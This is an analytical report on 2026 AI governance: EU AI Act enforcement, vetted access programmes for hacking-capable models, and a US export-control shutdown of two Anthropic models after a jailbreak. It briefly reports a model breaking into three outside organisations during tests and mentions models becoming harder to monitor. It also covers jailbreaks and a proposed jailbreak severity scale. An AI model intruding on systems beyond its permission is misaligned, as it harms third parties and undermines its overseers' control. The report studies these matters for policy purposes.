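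The new powers took effect within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article by 高 (2026) for the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the law, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Benifei urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

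The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, says supervision had been very cooperative until then. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers keep people or AI from stealing their models and how they monitor the models' use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

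Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and pointed out that the EU could recall models. By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had its own incident to explain, in which one of its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

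The Commission has asked both companies how many incidents there were, where in the EU they had effects, and what has changed since. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on the same subjects on 9 October.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has so far publicly used only the first of its four powers against the two companies.

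### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

Any case against OpenAI or Anthropic may depend on an exemption for research. Article 2 of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and lawyers have argued that the Act therefore does not cover them, according to Constantin.

The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, as well as from its sale or use. That wording would mean little if everything that happened during development were exempt. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

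The exemption also applies only to what happens before release, so the company would find it harder to rely on if an agent ran on a model that Europeans could already buy. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU.

Article 2 also excludes testing in "real world conditions" from the exemption. Hugging Face's servers were real-world systems, but OpenAI had not meant to test anything on them, so a court might decide that the phrase covers only planned trials outside the laboratory.

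The Commission's reading seems stronger for models already on sale than for ones that no customer has used. If the courts reject it, the EU will be unable to act on accidents that happen before a model's release. The legislature could then require providers to report any test in which a model reaches outside systems, whether or not the model is on sale.

### Burden, vague rules and delayed launches

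Companies complain about the cost of complying. The complaint is fairly weak for the largest developers. The heaviest duties apply to only a few providers, most of the work overlaps with what they have promised elsewhere, and a framework written for the Code can also serve in California. A smaller European firm that crosses the compute threshold has a better case, because it must meet the same duties with fewer staff.

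The EU lightened the Act in July 2026, when its simplification package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, became law. The package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But it left the duties on general-purpose models and the powers in Articles 91 and 92 essentially unchanged. It also centralised enforcement for these models in the AI Office, as McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026) notes. The AI Office can question the maker of a model now, but because of the delay, an employer that uses that model to sort job applicants has another year before the high-risk rules apply.

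Vague standards are a more serious problem, since a company could face a large fine for misjudging what "adequate" means. More precise rules would soon be out of date, though, and the Code gives companies a fairly safe way to comply. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty further by publicly explaining its decisions, so that other companies can learn from them.

Another objection is that strict rules delay launches, leaving Europeans with older tools. In 2024 Meta withheld a multimodal version of its Llama model from the EU, and Apple postponed its AI features there. But Meta's dispute was mainly about using personal data for training, and Apple blamed EU competition law. Neither case is evidence about the Act's duties on general-purpose models, which did not apply until August 2025. Measuring the Act's own effect would require comparing European and American release dates before and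 after that date and separating out the effects of other laws.

### Too few testers and too much secrecy

The AI Office may not have enough people to use its powers well. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. METR has six people at Anthropic alone. The AI Office can draw on the Scientific Panel and hire outside experts, but the independence rules make that harder because the Commission must take into account any contract an expert has had with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The evaluators who know these models best, including METR and Apollo Research, work with the companies, so the Commission may have to choose between experienced evaluators and more independent ones.

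In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, for example on computing power and test results. Building this capacity deserves priority over new legal powers, because a right to inspect a model's weights is of little use if nobody in the office has time to do it.

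The other weakness is secrecy. The Act rightly protects trade secrets and other confidential information that officials collect. But Virkkunen would not even name the companies that received the August requests, and the public learned about the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic largely from journalists. Officials may now know much more about frontier models than they did a year ago, but a school or hospital choosing a model has very little new information.

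The Commission could publish more without revealing sensitive information. It could name the companies it has sent formal requests to, state the subject of each request, and say whether each company answered on time. It could also publish yearly totals of serious incidents by type of harm, which would give ministries and researchers their first official count.

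## Access programmes run by AI companies: Project Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber

The American state laws and the EU's AI Act leave developers free to choose their customers. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic became much more selective about who can use their models that are good at hacking. Both now check each applicant's identity and intended use, and relax some safeguards for those they approve.

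OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February, with automated identity checks for individuals. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, giving a few dozen organisations it had chosen access to a model that no other customer could use. The two programmes have since become more similar.

### Why defenders get a head start

Finding flaws in software takes the same skill whether the aim is to fix them or exploit them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user might be a programmer about to release an app or a thief who has stolen the app's code. A filter that checks only the request has to allow both or refuse both. If the company knows who is asking, it can also use that information to decide whether to help.

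Anthropic also expected other developers to have models like Claude Mythos Preview before long, and argued that letting the people who maintain important software use it first would give them some months to repair that software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of 7 April, describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had used it to find thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

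The head start is useful only if attackers cannot get the model or the lists of flaws that defenders produce with it. Maintainers also have to write patches (corrections to the code), and users have to install them, before attackers find the same flaws. The head start also depends on no rival releasing an equally capable model to everyone in the meantime.

The first condition gets harder to meet as a programme grows. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that a model that only selected defenders can use is an obvious target for theft. The model's security depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner organisation, so each new partner adds another place where a login can leak.

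Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored nearly as well on cybersecurity tests, according to Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt. This undermined Anthropic's plan only to a limited extent, because OpenAI also vets users before giving them models with fewer safeguards. A developer that lets anyone download its weights cannot vet its users, and the memo puts Chinese models only three to seven months behind American ones.

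### How Anthropic chose its partners

Project Glasswing began with Anthropic and eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model, Mythos Preview, to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic offered free use worth up to $100 million and said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

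On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also joined, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives only general reasons for the choice of partners. It says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that Anthropic estimated a major attack could affect more than 100 million people for most partners.

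A week later, Anthropic offered the partners a stronger model, Mythos 5, and released a version of it called Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 passes many questions about hacking and biology, including some from people doing legitimate security work, to a weaker model. Three days after the release, a US export-control order interrupted access to both models.

In August, Anthropic tried a method that requires less trust in the user. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that run Mythos 5 in the background. A customer runs a tool on its own code and receives a list of flaws with suggested patches, but cannot give the model other instructions, such as to write an attack. This is a sensible way to reach many more defenders, though a precise description of an unpatched flaw gives an attacker much of what they need.

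Since 6 October, organisations and individuals have been able to apply for direct access through an enlarged Cyber Verification Program. The existing Glasswing members are moving to its highest tier.

### From application to use

Anthropic now has three tiers of vetted access. OpenAI has two, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's help pages.

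| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Studying malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Identity or business registration; a description of the work; for organisations, basic account security |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Proof of a serious testing team, background checks, company-controlled devices |
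| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Testing the most critical systems, such as power grids | Authority to test such systems, and a need that Red Team Access does not meet |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Much the same as Defense Access | Identity and purpose; for individuals, a paid account and a physical security key |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks, writing exploits | Separate approval, with stronger verification and access controls |

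A ten-person firm that breaks into clients' systems, with their permission, to find weak points might apply for Red Team Access. One of its administrators would apply from the company's account and give the firm's legal name, address and registration number. The firm also needs a credential in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a catalogued flaw. Without one, it must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, publish information about its services, and supply a recent test report, contract or client reference.

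Anthropic aims to answer in two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews. It aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days. Once the firm is approved, its administrator turns on access for the testers named in the application. This approval covers only the firm's own systems and independent research, so the firm needs a second approval to work for clients. The clients may then see finished reports but may not use the model or read its raw output.

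An individual applying to OpenAI for Daybreak Blue must first secure their account by setting up at least two strong sign-in methods, one of them a physical key, and no longer using passwords or codes sent by email or text message. Someone who loses every key may lose the account. The applicant then goes through an identity check, and OpenAI may still reject the application.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, to show what an approved user gains. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working attack on the flaw and offered safer help, such as a way to detect affected versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the attack but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which went only to a small group of defenders, set up an attack on the live site and tried it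 successfully on a test server. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

Both companies prohibit some uses for everyone. Anthropic forbids denial-of-service attacks, extortion, physical damage and election interference in every tier. OpenAI's terms prohibit credential theft, unauthorised access and helping sanctioned groups.

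Both companies also monitor what approved users do. Anthropic normally requires users to let it retain their data, and by default people review requests that its automated systems flag. Organisations with an exemption can use the programme internally without Anthropic retaining their data. OpenAI uses automated monitoring and does not grant zero data retention by default. Monitoring is necessary because vetting users before giving them access cannot show what they will do a month later. But when a hospital's security team uses the model, it describes the hospital's security weaknesses, so the stored conversations would be valuable to anyone who stole them.

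Either company can end access, but the customer would still have any attack it had already written and saved. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees a violation. OpenAI's published participant terms allow it to suspend or terminate access without a refund. The customer must report suspected misuse immediately. If someone uses the customer's credentials in breach of the terms, the customer must also cover any resulting third-party claims against OpenAI, without the usual cap on its liability.

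### The same method in biology

OpenAI also limits access to vetted users for GPT-Rosalind, a model it released in April 2026 for biology and drug discovery. The concern is that people could use models trained on biological data to design dangerous pathogens. More than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on such data, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

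Access to GPT‑Rosalind, OpenAI's model for life sciences research, began with business customers in the United States. According to The Decoder, an organisation had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit the model to approved users in secure settings. A member of staff reviewed each application, according to OpenAI's *Request access*. In September the programme opened to eligible organisations worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). As with the cyber tiers, a paid subscription alone does not give access.

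The head-start argument applies poorly to biology. A software company can repair a flaw in two weeks and send the patch to a million computers, but no one can do that for people exposed to a new virus. Vetting in biology therefore has to keep the model from dangerous users for as long as the danger lasts, which is much harder if other developers catch up within months. But a university or drug company is easier to verify than a lone security researcher, because it has a laboratory, a registered address and usually a safety committee.

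### What the first months produced

Glasswing's best results came from organisations that own their code. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla had found with an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier scan with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla may not have put the same effort into both scans, but the increase was twelvefold, so the better model probably explains much of it.

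Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reports that Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. It adds that Cloudflare's team considered the rate of false alarms better than that of human testers. Cloudflare's own account is more guarded. It warns that a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, and that staff must spend time dismissing each doubtful one, but it still calls Mythos Preview a clear improvement.

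In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The partners have not published how many they fixed.

Anthropic has published more about open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. It scanned over 1,000 projects, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those and confirmed 1,587 as real flaws and 1,094 as serious, so the model tended to overrate severity. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Openwall (2026), quoting Anthropic's public dashboard, lists 1,596 reported and 97 patched for flaws of every severity.

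Those early numbers were bound to be low, since maintainers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. That delay is a weaker explanation for the low count five months into Glasswing, when the security firm VulnCheck found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, spread over 113 projects. If the two counts are comparable, maintainers had fixed about 30 flaws a month since May. At that pace, the 1,499 reported flaws that were still unpatched in May would take about four years to fix, even if Anthropic reported no more.

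The true position is probably better than that, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may not notice. Some of the reports are also probably wrong. VulnCheck questioned Anthropic's claim that over 91% of its findings were genuine, because the ledger held more withdrawn or duplicate reports than fixed ones. In the widely used program curl, only one of five reported vulnerabilities turned out to be real. The ledger is weaker evidence of false findings than it looks, since a duplicate can describe a real flaw that was already reported. But duplicates still waste maintainers' time, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the company lowered several of its totals in November after finding many of them.

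The main obstacle is the shortage of people who can check reports and write patches. Several maintainers told Anthropic they lacked capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Companies repairing their own code move much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary public model. This suggests that, for many flaws, who has to do the repair matters more than whether the finder had the most powerful model.

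A patch also protects no one until people install it. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, even if users such as hospitals have not yet installed it. In the meantime, an attacker with a later model may find the same flaw. Three security organisations concluded in a joint report that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, according to CyberScoop.

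The head start has therefore helped large software companies much more than volunteers. Anthropic has responded by funding repairs. In August it announced $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source projects find and patch flaws, on top of $4 million in earlier donations. However, the credits pay for use of Claude, and volunteers may have a greater need for paid colleagues.

### Who was left out

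All eleven of Glasswing's outside launch partners are based in the United States. OpenAI began with a wider group, and its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. But the 17 participants listed in its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) are mostly large American financial and technology companies, such as Citi, Goldman Sachs, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Four smaller security firms received grants.

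Being left out harms some organisations more than others. A dental practice has no use for Mythos, and it benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows. A small security company that competes with CrowdStrike is worse off, because CrowdStrike can find flaws and build products with a tool the smaller company cannot buy. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. It also points out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from models they consider too risky to sell openly. They are therefore not neutral judges of who deserves access.

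Glasswing's first round excluded independent researchers, except those who maintained open-source software, who could apply separately. Since October, independent researchers have been able to apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, which includes its Mythos models. OpenAI, by contrast, has become more restrictive towards individuals with its newest models. Individuals can apply only for Daybreak Blue, which keeps OpenAI's standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. An independent researcher who passes every check therefore gets fewer refusals only on older models, while an organisation with Daybreak Red gets fewer refusals on the latest ones.

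The June expansion covered more than 15 countries but changed little for most of the world. A water company in a country without a partner still depends on foreign suppliers to find and fix flaws in its systems. Louise Marie Hurel argues in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that restricted access will push other governments to build their own models or adopt downloadable Chinese ones. That would also put more users beyond the reach of either programme.

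### Criteria and appeals

Hurel accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers but objects that each company invents its own. Hurel asks who sets the tiers, "on what published criteria", and what recourse a rejected applicant has.

When the commentary appeared in June, Anthropic had published little beyond its description of what Glasswing's partners had in common. The October rules are a considerable improvement because a testing firm can now read which credentials count and prepare them before it applies. However, Anthropic warns that meeting the listed requirements does not guarantee approval.

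OpenAI's criteria have not become as clear as it promised. In April it said it wanted "clear, objective criteria" to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access, and that deciding centrally who may defend themselves was neither practical nor appropriate. Identity checks fit that aim, but OpenAI now also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which a well-known bank can show much more easily than an unknown researcher.

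Neither company describes a way to appeal a rejection to anyone outside the company. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which helps if a document was missing but not if the company misjudged the applicant. Anthropic reviews every application for the highest tier with the US government. This gives the company better information about threats, but it also means that foreign applicants must satisfy both a private company and another country's officials.

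### Company discretion, shared standards or a government programme

The companies have a good case for starting these programmes on their own. Anthropic had a model it considered dangerous to release, no law specified whom to admit, and a public body would probably have needed months to agree on a procedure. By then rivals might have had similar models. Anthropic also suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be better suited to run such work. Urgency is a weaker justification for a programme that has run for eight months and now has standing rules.

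Hurel wants companies and governments to agree on shared names for levels of access and to publish what users must show to be trusted. They could borrow established security principles, such as giving users only the access their work requires and setting an end date for that access. Standards bodies are slow, so Hurel proposes starting with minimum disclosure rules and formalising the rest later. A common standard would spare small firms from preparing different evidence for each developer, but developers could no longer tighten the rules quickly on their own after an incident unless the standard allowed for emergencies.

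Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue in their IAPS memo that the company programmes focus on handing out access and do too little to turn it into better defence. They note that developers lack the government's classified intelligence, that hospitals and utilities cannot simply switch off their systems to install every patch, and that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models.

They propose that the White House lead a programme alongside the companies' own. A task force would identify which federal networks and infrastructure operators most need strong models, and officials would negotiate access for them, including to cheaper models. Agencies would use AI to find and fix flaws in government-owned software, which Glasswing does not cover. Government laboratories would also help operators develop other protections where patching is impractical.

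Given the backlog of unpatched flaws, that last kind of help looks more valuable than another list of approved users. The plan would do less for fairness, because it would put American agencies, contractors and infrastructure first and bring a hospital in Brazil no closer to access. If officials used classified intelligence to choose participants, applicants might learn even less about why they were rejected.

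The companies could fix part of the fairness problem without waiting for either plan. They could publish how many applicants they accept and reject, broken down by country and by the size and type of organisation, and give each rejected applicant a reason unless that reason would help an attacker. They could also let a small outside panel review disputed rejections. The panel would need some knowledge of security and access to confidential evidence, but not access to the model or any list of flaws.

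## The June 2026 export-control order against two Anthropic models

Until June 2026, American AI companies decided for themselves who could use their frontier models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control law, which governs what companies may send abroad, to bar every foreign national from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

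### From release to return

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, had stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak in Fable 5 and reported it to the company. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

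At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Under the letter's terms, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence until further notice to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The term covers people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, so it would include a French engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline, although Anthropic's other models stayed available.

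On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department did not publish its legal reasoning, so lawyers had to reconstruct it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, bases the most likely version on three parts of export-control law:

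- The export regulations cover "technology" as well as goods. Technology here means information necessary to develop or use an item that the regulations control.
- Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.
- An "is informed" letter tells one company that it needs a licence from now on. The department can send one without proposing a rule and inviting public comment, and had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

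Journalists obtained Lutnick's letter a few days later, and it was indeed an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter restricted foreigners from every country, but relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from a specific group of countries, including China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* adds that these letters usually concern particular buyers. The rule might justify refusing a Chinese military laboratory, but it is hard to see how it justifies refusing foreigners with no connection to military intelligence, such as a Canadian accountant.

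The order's legality also depends on whether it restricted the models' weights, dangerous answers, or all use of the models.

Weights are the clearest case because they are the technology itself, and sending a copy abroad is an export in the ordinary sense. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a restriction on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees but not its customers.

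The department could instead argue that some answers are controlled technology. If a model gave a foreigner instructions for building a hacking tool that the regulations control, those instructions might be information necessary to develop that tool. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter named the models but did not identify particular answers or the controlled items they would help anyone build. This theory also supports blocking dangerous answers more readily than banning all use. Rozenshtein notes that to justify a complete ban, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop such answers.

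The order mostly affected remote use, which the department's export rules may not cover. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside those rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

The department could cite distillation as a reason for treating every conversation with a chatbot as an export, but the reason seems weak. In distillation, users copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But people can also, with effort, work out a program's source code from the version that runs on their computer, and the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version.

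Congress has considered extending the law to remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department control a foreigner's access to an item over the internet if the commerce secretary decides its use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The vote suggests that many members thought the department lacked this power, though legislatures also pass laws to remove doubt about existing powers.

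The Senate version is much narrower. It covers only rented computing infrastructure, and only users connected with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. Lutnick could probably have stopped a German bank from using Fable 5 under the House version, but the Senate version would not have allowed it.

IAPS also questions whether the June letter covered remote use at all. The letter referred to the "sending or taking of the model out of the United States", which could mean just the weights. Anthropic had a few hours to decide and faced criminal penalties if it guessed wrong, so it understandably chose the broader reading.

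No court settled whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company, sued on 23 June but dropped its case once access returned. The order was fully effective for as long as the government wanted, although Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground".

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on science and technology, gave the government's account the day after the order. In a post that New Kerala (2026) quotes at length, he wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had shown officials the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it. "Dario refused," Sacks wrote. He said he could not understand how a company that had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon could dismiss a jailbreak that made such a weapon usable.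 Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that, according to Sacks, the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company had seen the jailbreak reveal a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The government had given it only verbal evidence. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new frontier model.

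Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, reports that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said that every other model it tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

The two sides also disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not explain the threat.

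Much of the disagreement about the jailbreak arose because Anthropic looked at what it had produced, while the government worried about what it might lead to. The jailbreak seems to have produced very little that attackers could not get elsewhere. But an official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, so a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards could matter more than the same weakness in a less capable model. That worry was reasonable, but neither the government nor Amazon has published evidence that the jailbreak could reach the abilities unique to Mythos. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the response was "way out of line" with its contents. On the public evidence, a worldwide shutdown was disproportionate.

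Officials also gave inconsistent reasons for the order. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems (*Scoop*, 2026). If so, Anthropic could not have ended the shutdown by changing Fable 5, but Sacks said that a fix would end it.

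Some people suspected the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had blacklisted it. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Officials also had a security complaint. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 the government had approved, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China.

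### What the government kept to itself

Even Lutnick's letter reached the public only through journalists, and it contained no technical evidence. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent the department a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked who had evaluated the models, whether the department had tested rival models by the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted.

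Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, answered a little of this at a House hearing in July. He said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that another part of the department handled such evaluations. S&P Global (2026) reports that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and that Kessler said the law did not require them to. The public has never seen the evaluation, any comparison with rival models, or the standard that Anthropic failed to meet.

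### The terms of the settlement

Lutnick's letter of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 companies and institutions, according to a Reuters report cited in The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Lutnick could change the list "at any time". For four days, therefore, the government decided which organisations could use a private company's model.

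The letter of 30 June lifted the remaining controls. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on procedures for releasing these and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department may reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if "circumstances change".

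Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and promises no notice, hearing or appeal. The law firm represented Legion, so it is not neutral, but the objection is sound. Neither Anthropic nor its customers can know in advance which changed circumstances would bring back the controls on its best models.

Anthropic has published more about what it agreed to do. It promised to give officials early access to new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests from ordinary users.

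In September Lutnick said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Kessler had already told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools" it could use if they ignored the government's voluntary process for reviewing new models. After the June order, developers could not assume they could ignore that process without consequences.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

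Software security has a common scale for rating flaws in code, but Anthropic and the government had none for jailbreaks. In July Anthropic published a draft, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It rates a jailbreak on four points:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different kinds of target or attack it works for.
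- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The sum of the ratings determines the jailbreak's level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level if the sum understates the danger, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

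A hypothetical finding with the highest ratings for breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability would still get CJS-0 if it scored zero for capability gain. A finding with the highest rating on all four criteria should get CJS-4, since no jailbreak can score higher. Anthropic says it would start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it had confirmed a jailbreak of that severity.

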